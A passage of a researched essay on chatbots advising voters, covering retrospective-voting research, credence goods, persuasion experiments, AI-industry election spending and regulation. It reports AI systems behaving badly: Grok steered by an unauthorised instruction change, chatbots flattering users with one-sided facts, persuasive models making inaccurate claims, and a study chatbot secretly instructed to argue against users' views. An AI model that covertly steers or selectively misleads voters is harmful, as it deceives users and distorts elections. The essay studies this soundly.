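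Gemini's errors were still large and lopsided. For 32% of voters, the formula, using party positions from expert surveys, found a better match than Gemini did. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, against 19% under the formula, and the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, against 5%. Most mistakes were between parties on the right, such as recommending the AfD to a voter whose best match was the Christian Democrats. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may be more prominent in the training text, or that Gemini may place the Christian Democrats closer to the centre on immigration than the experts do, but they cannot tell which.

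The test was also easier than real use because it gave the chatbot exact numbers for three issues, while real users write something like "I'm worried about rents and I don't trust anyone". Closeness on three issues also leaves out competence and honesty, so some of the voters whose choices Gemini "improved" may have had good reasons for their original choice.

### Chatbots that inform

When chatbots explain party positions and leave the choice to the voter, the results are better. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes three experiments that the political scientist Semra Sevi and her colleagues ran with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who had no party loyalty. The chatbot discussed the issues each person cared about, using passages from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Participants' knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage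 points on those issues and about 4 on others. Their party preferences and voting intentions barely changed.

The documents probably matter. The German chatbot wahl.chat similarly answers from party manifestos, and it tells users when a manifesto doesn't cover their question. Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025), in *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, built a voting chatbot on GPT-4o without such documents and had 331 Germans use it before the 2024 European election. People with less education were more likely to feel informed by it, but many participants didn't trust it because it didn't disclose its sources. Feeling informed is also weaker evidence than Sevi's measure, since a fluent wrong answer can also make people feel informed.

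Chatbots may help most with races that nobody has time to research. In the Astral Codex Ten post that also covered the college tax, Alexander describes telling Claude his political outlook and asking about each contest in the June 2026 California primary. For state schools superintendent, Claude compared eight candidates and recommended Al Muratsuchi, who had co-written a law that funded phonics-based reading lessons. Alexander voted for another candidate, but Muratsuchi was his close second choice.

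He graded Claude on ten races he had found difficult, giving an A if it picked the candidate he finally voted for, a B for his second choice in a large field and a C for a choice he could understand but disagreed with. It got five As, three Bs and two Cs. Some of the lower grades came from things he hadn't mentioned, such as his habit of casting a protest vote in races that don't matter. He had also said he was keen on building more housing, and Claude treated him almost as a single-issue voter.

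The grades are somewhat too high because Alexander read Claude's advice before he made up his mind, and he admits the test had no strict controls. Still, he spent about two hours on the ballot and estimates he was 50% happier with his choices than he would have been without AI. With no time for research, he would have trusted Claude over a newspaper's endorsements or a straight party vote.

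## Can voters judge from their own experience whether a government made them better off?

If voters could tell after four years whether a government had made them better off, they could stop using an advisor that had advised them badly. It would then matter less that nobody can grade the forecast itself. Political scientists have studied whether voters can judge this for more than fifty years, mostly through retrospective voting, in which voters reward or punish a government for how things went while it held office.

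### Governments gain votes when the economy does well

Kramer (1971), in *Short-Term Fluctuations in U.S. Voting Behavior, 1896–1964*, assumed that voters consider only whether the governing party has performed satisfactorily by some simple standard. Models based on this assumption explained close to two-thirds of the variation in the national House vote. Growth in income per person, after inflation, was the main economic factor. Unemployment and inflation had little separate effect.

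That result describes whole electorates and doesn't show what any one voter was thinking about. She might judge the government by her own finances, which political scientists call pocketbook voting, or by the state of the national economy, called sociotropic voting. Kinder and Kiewiet (1981), in *Sociotropic Politics*, compared the two and found surprisingly little evidence of pocketbook voting. Among Americans who skipped the 1972 congressional election but voted in 1974, for example, private economic misfortune was unrelated to which party they chose. Voters whose experience of unemployment had worsened between those elections were somewhat more likely to switch to the Democrats, but most such effects were weak.

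Later surveys mostly agree. Budi (2024), in *How Should Individual-Level Economic Voting Studies Measure Perceptions?*, pooled 100 estimates from 32 articles in leading journals. By Budi's averages, a voter with an even chance of backing the government becomes about 57% likely to back it if she thinks the national economy has done well, and about 54% likely if she thinks her own finances have, though the margins of error overlap. Expecting her own finances to improve, which is what "you will be better off" refers to, raises the chance only to about 51%, but just 12 of the 100 estimates measured this.

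Surveys suggest that voters give more weight to the national economy than to their own finances. Kramer (1983), in *The ecological fallacy revisited*, argued that the surveys were misleading, and that their results are compatible with people voting entirely on their own finances. Suppose the government's policies add 1,000 a year to every household's income. One voter also gets a promotion worth 5,000, while another loses 3,000 in overtime pay. If both know that the government didn't cause these other changes, both credit it with 1,000 and vote for it. A survey would find no link between income changes and votes, because the voter who is 6,000 up and the one who is 2,000 down vote the same way. If policy costs everyone 1,000 in the next term, both vote against the government, so the national vote follows the economy even though each person is voting on their own finances.

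Kramer's explanation works only if voters can separate the government's part of a change in income from the rest.

### What Swedish tax records show

In *Digging into the Pocketbook*, Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017) matched interviews from Sweden's 2010 election study with tax records of each household's income over the previous four years, data that earlier researchers lacked. The interviewers had asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how much the national economy and their own economic situation had improved or worsened over the past 12 months.

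Using the survey answers alone, Healy and colleagues got the usual result. Each step up the scale for the national economy made a person 18 percentage points more likely to vote for the governing centre-right Alliance, compared with only about 5 points for each step up in personal finances. They then replaced each answer about personal finances with the answer that the person's tax records would predict. This removes much of the noise from, for example, two people with the same raise ticking different boxes. The effect of personal finances rose to 22 points per step, compared with 15 for the national economy. The margin of error for the 22 runs from about 4 to 40, so the result supports the claim that personal finances matter at least as much as the national economy, but not that they matter more.

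The Alliance won in 2006 and cut taxes on earnings almost immediately. Income changes in that first year were the most strongly linked to people's votes in 2010, while changes during the worldwide recession that followed were much more weakly linked. Healy and colleagues conclude that voters gave the government credit for its tax cut and did not blame it for a recession it had not caused.

This is probably the best evidence that experience can teach voters something about a government, but it is a favourable case. A tax cut has a date and appears on a payslip, so anyone can compare the new deduction with the old one. Healy and colleagues note that people may notice small changes in their own lives when politicians talk about them constantly, so some of the credit may have come from the Alliance's publicity. The main analysis covers 514 people in one election, and the records do not cover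 house prices, job security or local living costs.

People's descriptions of their own finances were also less reliable than one might expect. Even among those who said their situation had become "much worse", incomes had risen on average after inflation. Among people with the same income history, Alliance voters rated their own finances about a quarter of a step higher than other voters, and the national economy about half a step higher.

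### Judging four years by the last one

American presidential election results follow the election-year economy far more closely than growth over the whole term. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, used surveys and experiments to find out why. Most voters meant to judge a president on total growth, but they lacked that figure and used the latest conditions instead.

Growth in the last year of a term can differ a lot from growth over the whole term. Suppose the economy grows by 4%, 3%, 2% and 0% in the four years of one president's term, and by −1%, 0%, 1% and 4% in another's. Someone whose pay starts at 40,000 and follows the economy ends the first term on about 43,700 and the second on about 41,600. A voter who looks only at the final year would keep the second president and vote out the first, under whom pay grew more. *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic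 Growth* (Lenz, 2014) compares this way of choosing to a coin toss, because a president has limited control over when a recession arrives.

The Swedish team repeated the main experiment with 584 people from a representative survey and 1,374 volunteers. Participants looked at charts of yearly income growth under an imaginary government and rated how good the economy had been. Like Americans, they gave the last year too much weight, whereas voters in a real Swedish election had given the most weight to the first year. Healy, Persson and Snowberg think their income records are better evidence than imaginary charts. Alternatively, people may remember a tax cut more easily than a column of growth figures. If the error comes from missing information, as Healy and Lenz argue, an adviser could reduce it by giving voters the four-year total, though this would not explain why incomes had changed.

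*Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making* (Huber, Hill and Lenz, 2012) used games in which people judged a fictional incumbent, without the complications of real politics. Players gave recent results too much weight when they knew that an election was near or when rhetoric drew attention to those results. They also let the outcome of an unrelated lottery influence whether they kept the incumbent, even though the game made it easy to separate the lottery from the incumbent's performance. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether the government caused a raise or a layoff.

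### Sharks, football and floods

In July 1916, sharks killed several swimmers off the New Jersey coast, and tourists stayed away. In their 2016 book *Democracy for Realists*, the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that people in beach communities voted against President Woodrow Wilson because of their losses. They compared beach counties with other New Jersey counties, adjusting for how each had voted in the previous election. According to Salon (2022), they estimated that the attacks lowered Wilson's vote share by more than 3 percentage points in the affected counties. If voters blame a president for shark attacks, they are unlikely to judge correctly which of their own troubles he caused.

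Fowler and Hall's *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2016) used data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect. Achen and Bartels's New Jersey result also became smaller and weaker when Fowler and Hall analysed it in other reasonable ways. When they applied the original method to elections in states with no shark attacks, it often produced effects of similar size. According to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, this raised the p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if sharks had no effect, from Achen and Bartels's estimate of about 0.01 to about 0.32. The New Jersey result is therefore weak evidence that shark attacks affect votes.

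Achen and Bartels replied that they had written about one summer in New Jersey and had never claimed that shark attacks in general sway presidential elections. The dispute continued with *Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), which returned to the case in *American Politics Research*.

A similar argument concerns an earlier paper, which reported that a win for the local college football team shortly before an election raised the incumbent party's vote. Anthony Fowler explains in Good Authority that he and Pablo Montagnes tested other predictions that should hold if the effect were real. One was that the effect should be strongest where people care most about football, but the apparent effect was stronger in counties with less interest in the sport. They concluded that the original finding was probably a fluke.

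Even if outside events do affect votes, that is not always a mistake. According to *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, a Journal of Politics blog post about this research, an event can reasonably affect an election even if no politician caused it. A flood, for example, can show whether the government maintained the flood defences.

Suppose voters think there is a 60% chance that the incumbent is competent and a 50% chance that the challenger is. Competent governments keep the damage low in 70% of floods, and incompetent ones do so in 30%. Without a flood, voters keep the incumbent. With a flood, there is a 46% chance of heavy damage, which lowers the probability that the incumbent is competent to 39%, so voters choose the challenger. Incumbents in this example therefore lose 46% of elections after a flood and none in dry years, even though voters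 judge them only on how they handled the flood.

This defence does not apply to a football match, which gives voters no information about a senator. Fowler and his co-authors therefore make a good case that voters are less foolish than the most famous examples suggest, but their work shows only that voters probably ignore obviously irrelevant events. It is much harder to judge whether a change in rent or overtime is relevant, because the government may or may not be responsible.

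### When the White House changes hands

The University of Michigan regularly asks Americans about their finances and the economy, and combines the answers into an index of consumer sentiment. Higher scores are more optimistic. Axios' *Democrats are gloomy about the economy, and Republicans are optimistic* (2024) reports how the index moved around Donald Trump's second victory, and Hsu (2026), in *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship*, gives figures for two low points in national sentiment:

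| | President | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Biden | 66.4 | 33.0 |
| October 2024 | Biden | 91.4 | 53.6 |
| December 2024 | Biden, with Trump elected | 70.9 | 81.6 |
| May 2026 | Trump | 32.8 | 84.6 |

Democrats and Republicans swapped positions on the sentiment index within two months, before Trump had taken office or changed any policy. Part of the index measures expectations, so a Democrat who expected tariffs to raise prices had reason to be more pessimistic in December than in October. But both groups were describing the same national economy, and at least one must have misjudged it. Democratic sentiment fell to 41.4 in March 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democratic sentiment hits record low as consumers fret Trump agenda* (2025). It had fallen only to 50.9 during the 2008 financial crisis. *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics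 Is Reshaping It* puts the recent gap between the parties at 55 points, compared with 13 points between the top and bottom thirds of households by income.

Bad news can still change how a president's supporters view the economy. Axios' *Republicans sour on the economy* (2026) reports that Republican sentiment fell from 97.1 in February 2026 to 82 by early September, its lowest level in either Trump presidency except for December 2020. The true fall may be larger, because if disappointed Republicans start calling themselves independents, the remaining Republicans will be more content than the original group. Hsu notes that about one person in five gives a different affiliation when the university interviews them again six or twelve months later.

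Party loyalty affects people's memories as well as their forecasts. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Wang, Koh and Monninger, 2026) reviews earlier research in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the federal deficit grew under Bill Clinton, although the budget reached its first surplus in decades during his presidency. Democrats were more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan, although it fell from 10.3% to 4.1%. Paying people for correct answers narrows such gaps, so some respondents seem to be supporting their party rather than stating what they believe.

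People's expectations about their own lives seem to be steadier than their views of the national economy. Wang and colleagues examined surveys around 12 presidential elections since 1980. When the presidency changed party, views of the national economy flipped sharply, while expectations about personal finances and the risk of losing a job barely moved. The surveys seldom recorded party affiliation, so the researchers inferred it from traits such as age, education and income. When they tested this method on people whose party they knew, it was right only 56.7% of the time. Such errors blur the differences between the parties, so the method could have missed a modest shift in personal expectations.

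Morning Consult (2025), a polling company, found that the share of Republicans who described their current finances as worse fell from 56.3% the day before the 2024 election to 26.5% four months later. The share of Democrats who did so rose by a smaller amount. Household budgets can hardly have changed enough in four months to explain these shifts.

Spending gives a better idea of what people believe about their own prospects, because a mistake costs them money. Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found large partisan shifts in expectations after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but no effect on household spending. However, spending on durable goods such as cars did rise more in strongly Republican counties after 2016, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which investors changed their shareholdings after their party won or lost.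 Still, most people don't seem to base their household budgets on their party's view of the economy.

This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that voters judge their own finances fairly soberly even when they exaggerate about the country's. But in the surveys Budi pooled, votes were linked more closely to judgements about the country, which partisanship distorts most.

### What a voter's experience leaves out

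Even a voter with a perfect memory and no party loyalty never experiences what her life would have been like under a different government. She can only compare her life now with her life four years ago.

Voters who judge an adviser by whether their own incomes rose can reward the wrong one. Suppose incomes would rise for 60% of voters under A and 61% under B. One chatbot tells all its users to vote for B, which is slightly better advice, and another tells all its users to vote for A. A wins, and four years later 60% of each chatbot's users have higher incomes. Among them, the first chatbot's users may well conclude that its warning about A was wrong, while the second's think they got good advice. The second chatbot is therefore likely to keep more of its users, even though its advice was worse.

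Comparing her finances with other people's solves only part of a voter's problem. Healy, Persson and Snowberg point out that each voter has just one observation of her own finances, which is too little to generalise from, and that she would do better to know how "people like you" had fared. They suspect that voters' views of the national economy partly serve this purpose. If a nurse learns that most nurses' pay has fallen behind prices, she can rule out that she was merely unlucky, but she still doesn't know whether nurses' pay would have done better under the other party.

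Voters' own experience is most useful when it is nearly obvious what would have happened otherwise, as with the Swedish tax cut or the loss of a benefit that the other party had promised to keep. It is least useful for effects that arrive slowly or through other people's decisions, such as a landlord's or an employer's.

### Throwing out disastrous governments

Defenders of retrospective voting reply that voters don't need to measure a government's effect precisely. In the standard models of electoral accountability, as Healy and colleagues describe them, votes depend only on whether the incumbent's performance is above or below some threshold. Kramer made a similar assumption in 1971. If people vote this way, a politician who wants another term has a reason to avoid a slump, even if voters can't explain what caused it.

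A small example shows how well such a rule can work. Suppose incomes grow by 6% over a term on average, with normally distributed variation due to luck and a standard deviation of 4 points. Voters remove the government whenever incomes have fallen.

| What the government's policies cost over the term | Chance that voters remove it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| 1 point of income growth | 11% |
| 3 points | 23% |
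| 10 points | 84% |

Voters who follow the rule usually punish a government that costs people a tenth of their income, and seldom punish one that does no harm. They don't need to know how they would have fared under another government, because luck alone rarely produces a result that bad. Partisanship weakens the threat of punishment, since many of a president's supporters will deny that anything is wrong. But Hsu finds that independents' views closely track the national average, whichever party holds the White House, so the voters most open to switching may also be the ones who notice a slump.

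The same table shows that the rule does little for someone choosing between two ordinary parties. A government that costs her 1 point of growth is almost as likely to stay in office as one that costs her nothing, and researchers have measured only tiny differences between parties in American states. The populist leaders discussed earlier were associated with a loss of about 0.7 points of growth a year, or roughly 3 points over a four-year term, and voters in this example would remove such a government less than a quarter of the time. A voter who judged her chatbot the same way would probably drop one that had recommended a catastrophic government, but she could spend the rest of her life following one whose advice cost her a few hundred a year.

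## How could advice that cannot be checked be used to manipulate voters?

Voters can't punish an adviser for serving them badly if they can't tell that it did. Customers of mechanics, surgeons and lawyers are often in the same position, and economists have studied what keeps such sellers honest.

### Services that buyers can never judge

Economists use the term credence good for a service whose quality buyers cannot judge even after receiving it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni wrote about such "credence" qualities in 1973. Buyers can judge a jacket before paying for it and a meal after eating it, but someone who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one would have lasted, because the car runs well either way.

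A seller who cares only about money will cheat when

g > q × L

Here g is the gain from cheating, q is the chance that the customer finds out, and L is the value of the business the seller would then lose. Suppose a mechanic makes 200 on a needless repair and would lose 1,500 if the customer found out. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected loss is 300, which is more than he gains by cheating. If the chance is only 5%, the expected loss falls to 75, and he gains more than he expects to lose. For a forecast of an election's effect on one voter, q is close to zero because she never observes what would have happened had the election gone the other way. Even a famous company with a great deal of business to lose would therefore risk little by misleading her.

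Some remedies for credence goods don't carry over to elections. A garage can offer a warranty on a repair, but nobody could prove a claim under a warranty on an election forecast. Nor can a second adviser check the forecast the way a second mechanic can check a gearbox, because no one can observe what would have happened if another candidate had won. In many countries, doctors prescribe drugs but don't sell them, so they don't profit from prescribing too many. That remedy does carry over, as long as the adviser's owner has no stake in who wins.

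A mechanic at least knows whether the gearbox is worn, but neither the election adviser nor the voter knows how the outcome would affect that voter. A slanted forecast can therefore be as well founded as an honest one and sound more certain.

### Misleading with true statements

A voter can check advice only when it is calculated from published tax and benefit rules, and even then an adviser can choose which calculation to show her.

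Suppose party A would cut a couple's income tax by 600 a year and, from the third year, abolish a childcare subsidy worth 1,500 a year to them. Party B would change neither. By year four, the couple's pay after tax will have risen by 1,200 a year whoever wins, and their child will start school at the end of that year.

| The adviser chooses | To favour A | To favour B |
|---|---|---|
| The measure | Your income tax will be 600 a year lower under A | From year three, you will get 1,500 a year less for childcare under A |
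| The horizon | Over the first two years, you will be 1,200 better off under A | Over the whole term, you will be 600 worse off under A |
| The comparison | In year four under A, you will have 300 more than today | In year four under A, you will have 900 less than under B |
| The household | Couples on your income without young children will gain 2,400 over the term under A | Couples on your income with a child in nursery will lose 600 over the term under A |

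A fact-checker would pass all eight statements. The couple would probably most like to know that they would be 600 worse off under A over the term, but that figure depends on how many years are counted. Once the child is at school, they keep the tax cut and lose nothing, so over eight years they would be 1,800 better off under A if the policies lasted that long.

An adviser that favours one party can usually find accurate evidence to support it. If ten independent measures, such as tax, rent and waiting times, were each equally likely to favour either of two parties, the chance that at least one favoured party A would be 99.9%. An adviser can also choose which figure to cite from a range. It could truthfully cite the lowest figure in the Budget Lab's range for the cost of Trump's proposed tariffs, for example, or one four times as large. The psychologist David Rand, a senior author of two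 experiments on AI persuasion, warns in a release on AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

### Steering, accidents and flattery

Someone who receives slanted advice can't tell from the advice alone whether anyone slanted it on purpose. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Someone had evidently steered the chatbot, but so clumsily that users noticed at once.

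The Japanese case described earlier, in which chatbots directed left-wing voters to the Communist Party, looks accidental, since no American developer had an obvious reason to want that result. But parties can learn to produce such results deliberately. In his Free Systems essay, Hall predicts that campaigns will write web pages for AI models to read, much as they once learned to write for search engines. He warns that any campaign with a competent web team could game an adviser that takes candidates' claims at face value. The company behind the adviser would then be passing on the campaign's slant to voters.

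A chatbot can also slant its advice to please the user. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might pick out information that reinforces the way a voter already leans, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". If the woman in the couple above mentioned that she usually votes for A, the chatbot could answer with the statements that favour A, while her neighbour, who votes for B, would get those that favour B. This could happen without anyone planning it, and the chatbot would show no overall lean towards either party.

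A tester can partly separate these causes by describing the same household many times and changing one detail. If the forecast changes when the user mentions a favourite party, the chatbot is flattering the user. If the chatbot still favours A after the tester swaps the two parties' plans in the documents the chatbot reads, it is reacting to the party's name. Neither result would show that the company intended the bias, because that would take access to the company's instructions and training records.

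### Experiments in changing voters' minds

Two studies published in December 2025 measured how much a chatbot can persuade people when instructed to. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. For the candidate elections, they randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

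*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 people in the American presidential experiment talked with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

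The chatbots had instructions to stay truthful, but they were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both studies (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger, covering 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a percentage scale, discussed it with a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

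Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions. The most effective one told the chatbot to give plenty of facts and evidence, and it shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the strongest persuaders less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts and evidence | Accurate claims with other instructions |
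|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, earlier experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, later experiment | 72% | 82% |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that chatbots with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. These chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which nearly 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average chatbot made 5.6, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. An AI model checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

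False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered much more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A company that wanted to steer voters would therefore lose little persuasive power by using only true claims, and fact-checkers would find no false claims.

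### Did anyone test "you will gain"?

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation. Some chatbots were given a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and some models were also trained on details such as age and party. This added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. The chatbots used the information to choose arguments for a position on a public issue, not to work out what a policy would do to the participant's own income. Lin and colleagues' chatbots argued mostly from candidates' policies.

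No published experiment seems to have tested whether "you would gain 900 a year under A" persuades people better than a general argument for A. A sum of money might be more persuasive because it sounds like a calculation, but surveys link votes more closely to views of the national economy than to people's expectations about their own finances. Researchers could easily test the effect of such claims by randomly giving participants a true household calculation, a selective one or none, and comparing their voting intentions.

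Several follow-ups test the limits of the December results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) reports that AI beat skilled human persuaders in text conversations, and notes that political campaigns reportedly already use AI to text back and forth with voters. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared models from four companies in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to be the most persuasive.

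An earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), assigned 5,267 people to a chatbot, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or neither, and found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the video. Lin and colleagues found larger effects than video advertisements typically have, but they compared their results with earlier research on advertising, while the 2025 experiment made people watch the video, which many would skip outside an experiment.

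### From the experiment to the living room

A field experiment published in November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla), shows how much the setting matters. The researchers built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers randomly gave some participants a version with secret instructions. Over the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, this version argued against the participant's view of it.

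The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 SD. At the end, another group had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret campaign would shift the result by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation would shift it by 21 points.

One reason for the gap is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw the topic. Even those who saw its arguments changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because the typical secret argument was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also rated the secretly instructed chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

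A voter who asks how an election would affect her raises the subject herself, so the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up, and she expects a long answer. The open conversation is the closer comparison in that respect, but it was about basic income, on which few people have firm views, so the effect would probably be smaller in a presidential race.

Few AI conversations involve requests for voting advice. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026 in which requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The 0.01% figure is consistent with the surveys in which about 5% of people said they had used AI to help choose a vote. If 5% of users ask once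 during a period in which the average user has 500 conversations, those requests make up 0.01% of all conversations.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that observers have overestimated AI's effect on elections. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. Campaigns and their allies spent over $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, and most voters still chose as their party loyalty and circumstances would suggest. The essay appeared five months before the December studies, but the field experiment supports its main point that persuasion is hard outside a survey.

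Still, the evidence on advertising may not apply to advice that people seek out, because advertisements reach people who didn't ask for them. Suppose 5% of voters ask a chatbot and its advice moves one in ten of them from party B to party A. A's share rises by half a point and the gap between the parties changes by one point. By Hanson's count, six of 57 American presidential elections were closer than that. A slant shared by several popular chatbots could therefore matter in a very close race, but rarely otherwise.

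Competition could limit the damage, but only for the parts of a forecast that somebody can verify. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that rivals with opposing interests can bring out the truth between them, provided that others can verify their claims. If one chatbot mentioned only the couple's tax cut, another could point out the lost subsidy. The rival must also see the claim. An opponent can answer a television advertisement, but nobody else sees what a chatbot tells one voter, and she may never ask another. Rival chatbots can also make the same mistake, as several did when they recommended the Japanese Communist Party.

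### Companies with a stake in the result

A mechanic may cheat customers to get paid for a repair. An AI company earns nothing directly from one person's vote, but it may still have a motive to mislead voters, because the governments they elect decide how strictly to regulate AI and whether states may pass their own rules.

Backers of AI companies have spent money on elections to influence AI regulation. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, that were spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them, and names OpenAI and the investment firm a16z as their backers. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the largest network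 got much of its money from an OpenAI executive or investors rather than the company itself.

That network, called Leading the Future, and its rival, Public First, spent $50.7 million between them in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it for or against Alex Bores, who lost after writing an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Public First opposes the industry's campaign against regulation, and Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a group in Public First's network. Companies on both sides of the regulation debate therefore had an interest in the results.

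Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. This spending is not evidence that a company has slanted its chatbot. But most campaign spending eventually appears in public records, while a change to a chatbot's instructions does not. A good place to look for a slant would be contests between candidates who disagree about AI regulation, because a test that only compares Democrats with Republicans could miss it.

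Researchers and commentators can have conflicts of interest too. Hall, whose proposals for better AI advisers appear throughout this debate, discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z's cryptocurrency arm.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political advertising on ChatGPT and forbids campaigns from using the company's products for mass messaging for or against a candidate. It also promises that ChatGPT will be objective by default and will not hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user. In principle, that last promise covers misleading users by choosing which facts to show them. The policy does not state whether ChatGPT may recommend a candidate. In NPR's example, ChatGPT told a voter that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose.

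Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that Claude should help people reach their own conclusions. Before each release, Anthropic tests whether Claude treats opposing political views with equal depth and care, and two models scored 95% and 96%. A chatbot could score 100% on this test and still choose a time horizon that favors one party. The policy has no explicit rule about recommending candidates either, and practice varies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Claude advised a Democrat to vote for Karen Bass over Nithya Raman in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. The voter wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt.

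Google's position is less clear. On 10 September 2026, Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that Google was restricting Gemini's answers about elections and candidates worldwide to avoid spreading outdated or false information. The same day, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) described Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude as becoming more open to questions about the American midterms. The restrictions may have varied by product and type of question.

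### Audits and laws

Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders can catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot writes. An audit of election forecasts could use the paired households described above. If a chatbot favoured A in 50% of answers to neutral users and 60% of answers to users who say they like A, auditors would need about 390 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would cost little. Auditing a chatbot that remembers its users would be harder, since a test account has no history. As with the consistency checks described earlier, passing an audit would not show that the forecasts are right.

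Journalists would read audits of chatbot voting advice, even though most voters never would. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) points to the Dutch data protection authority's October 2025 warning against using chatbots for voting advice, which received wide coverage. In a later test, before the March 2026 municipal elections, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones. Erikson proposes that governments require independent audits and company policies on voting advice, while keeping the advice itself legal.

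In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson thinks the ban takes away a tool that could help people who find party platforms hard to use. The ban could also be hard to apply to forecasts. A chatbot that tells a voter she would lose 900 a year under one candidate has not recommended the other, though she may well take the forecast as a recommendation.

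The European Union's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence the result of an election or how people vote. The category excludes tools that voters never deal with directly, such as software for organising a campaign. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. An application built to tell people how to vote seems to fit the definition. A general chatbot is a harder case, because its maker can say it never intended the chatbot to influence votes.

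The EU already requires political advertisements to disclose who they target and how. Erikson notes that large online platforms responded by refusing all political advertisements there. AI companies could respond similarly to strict rules on voting advice, by having their chatbots refuse to give it.

### The cost of refusing to answer

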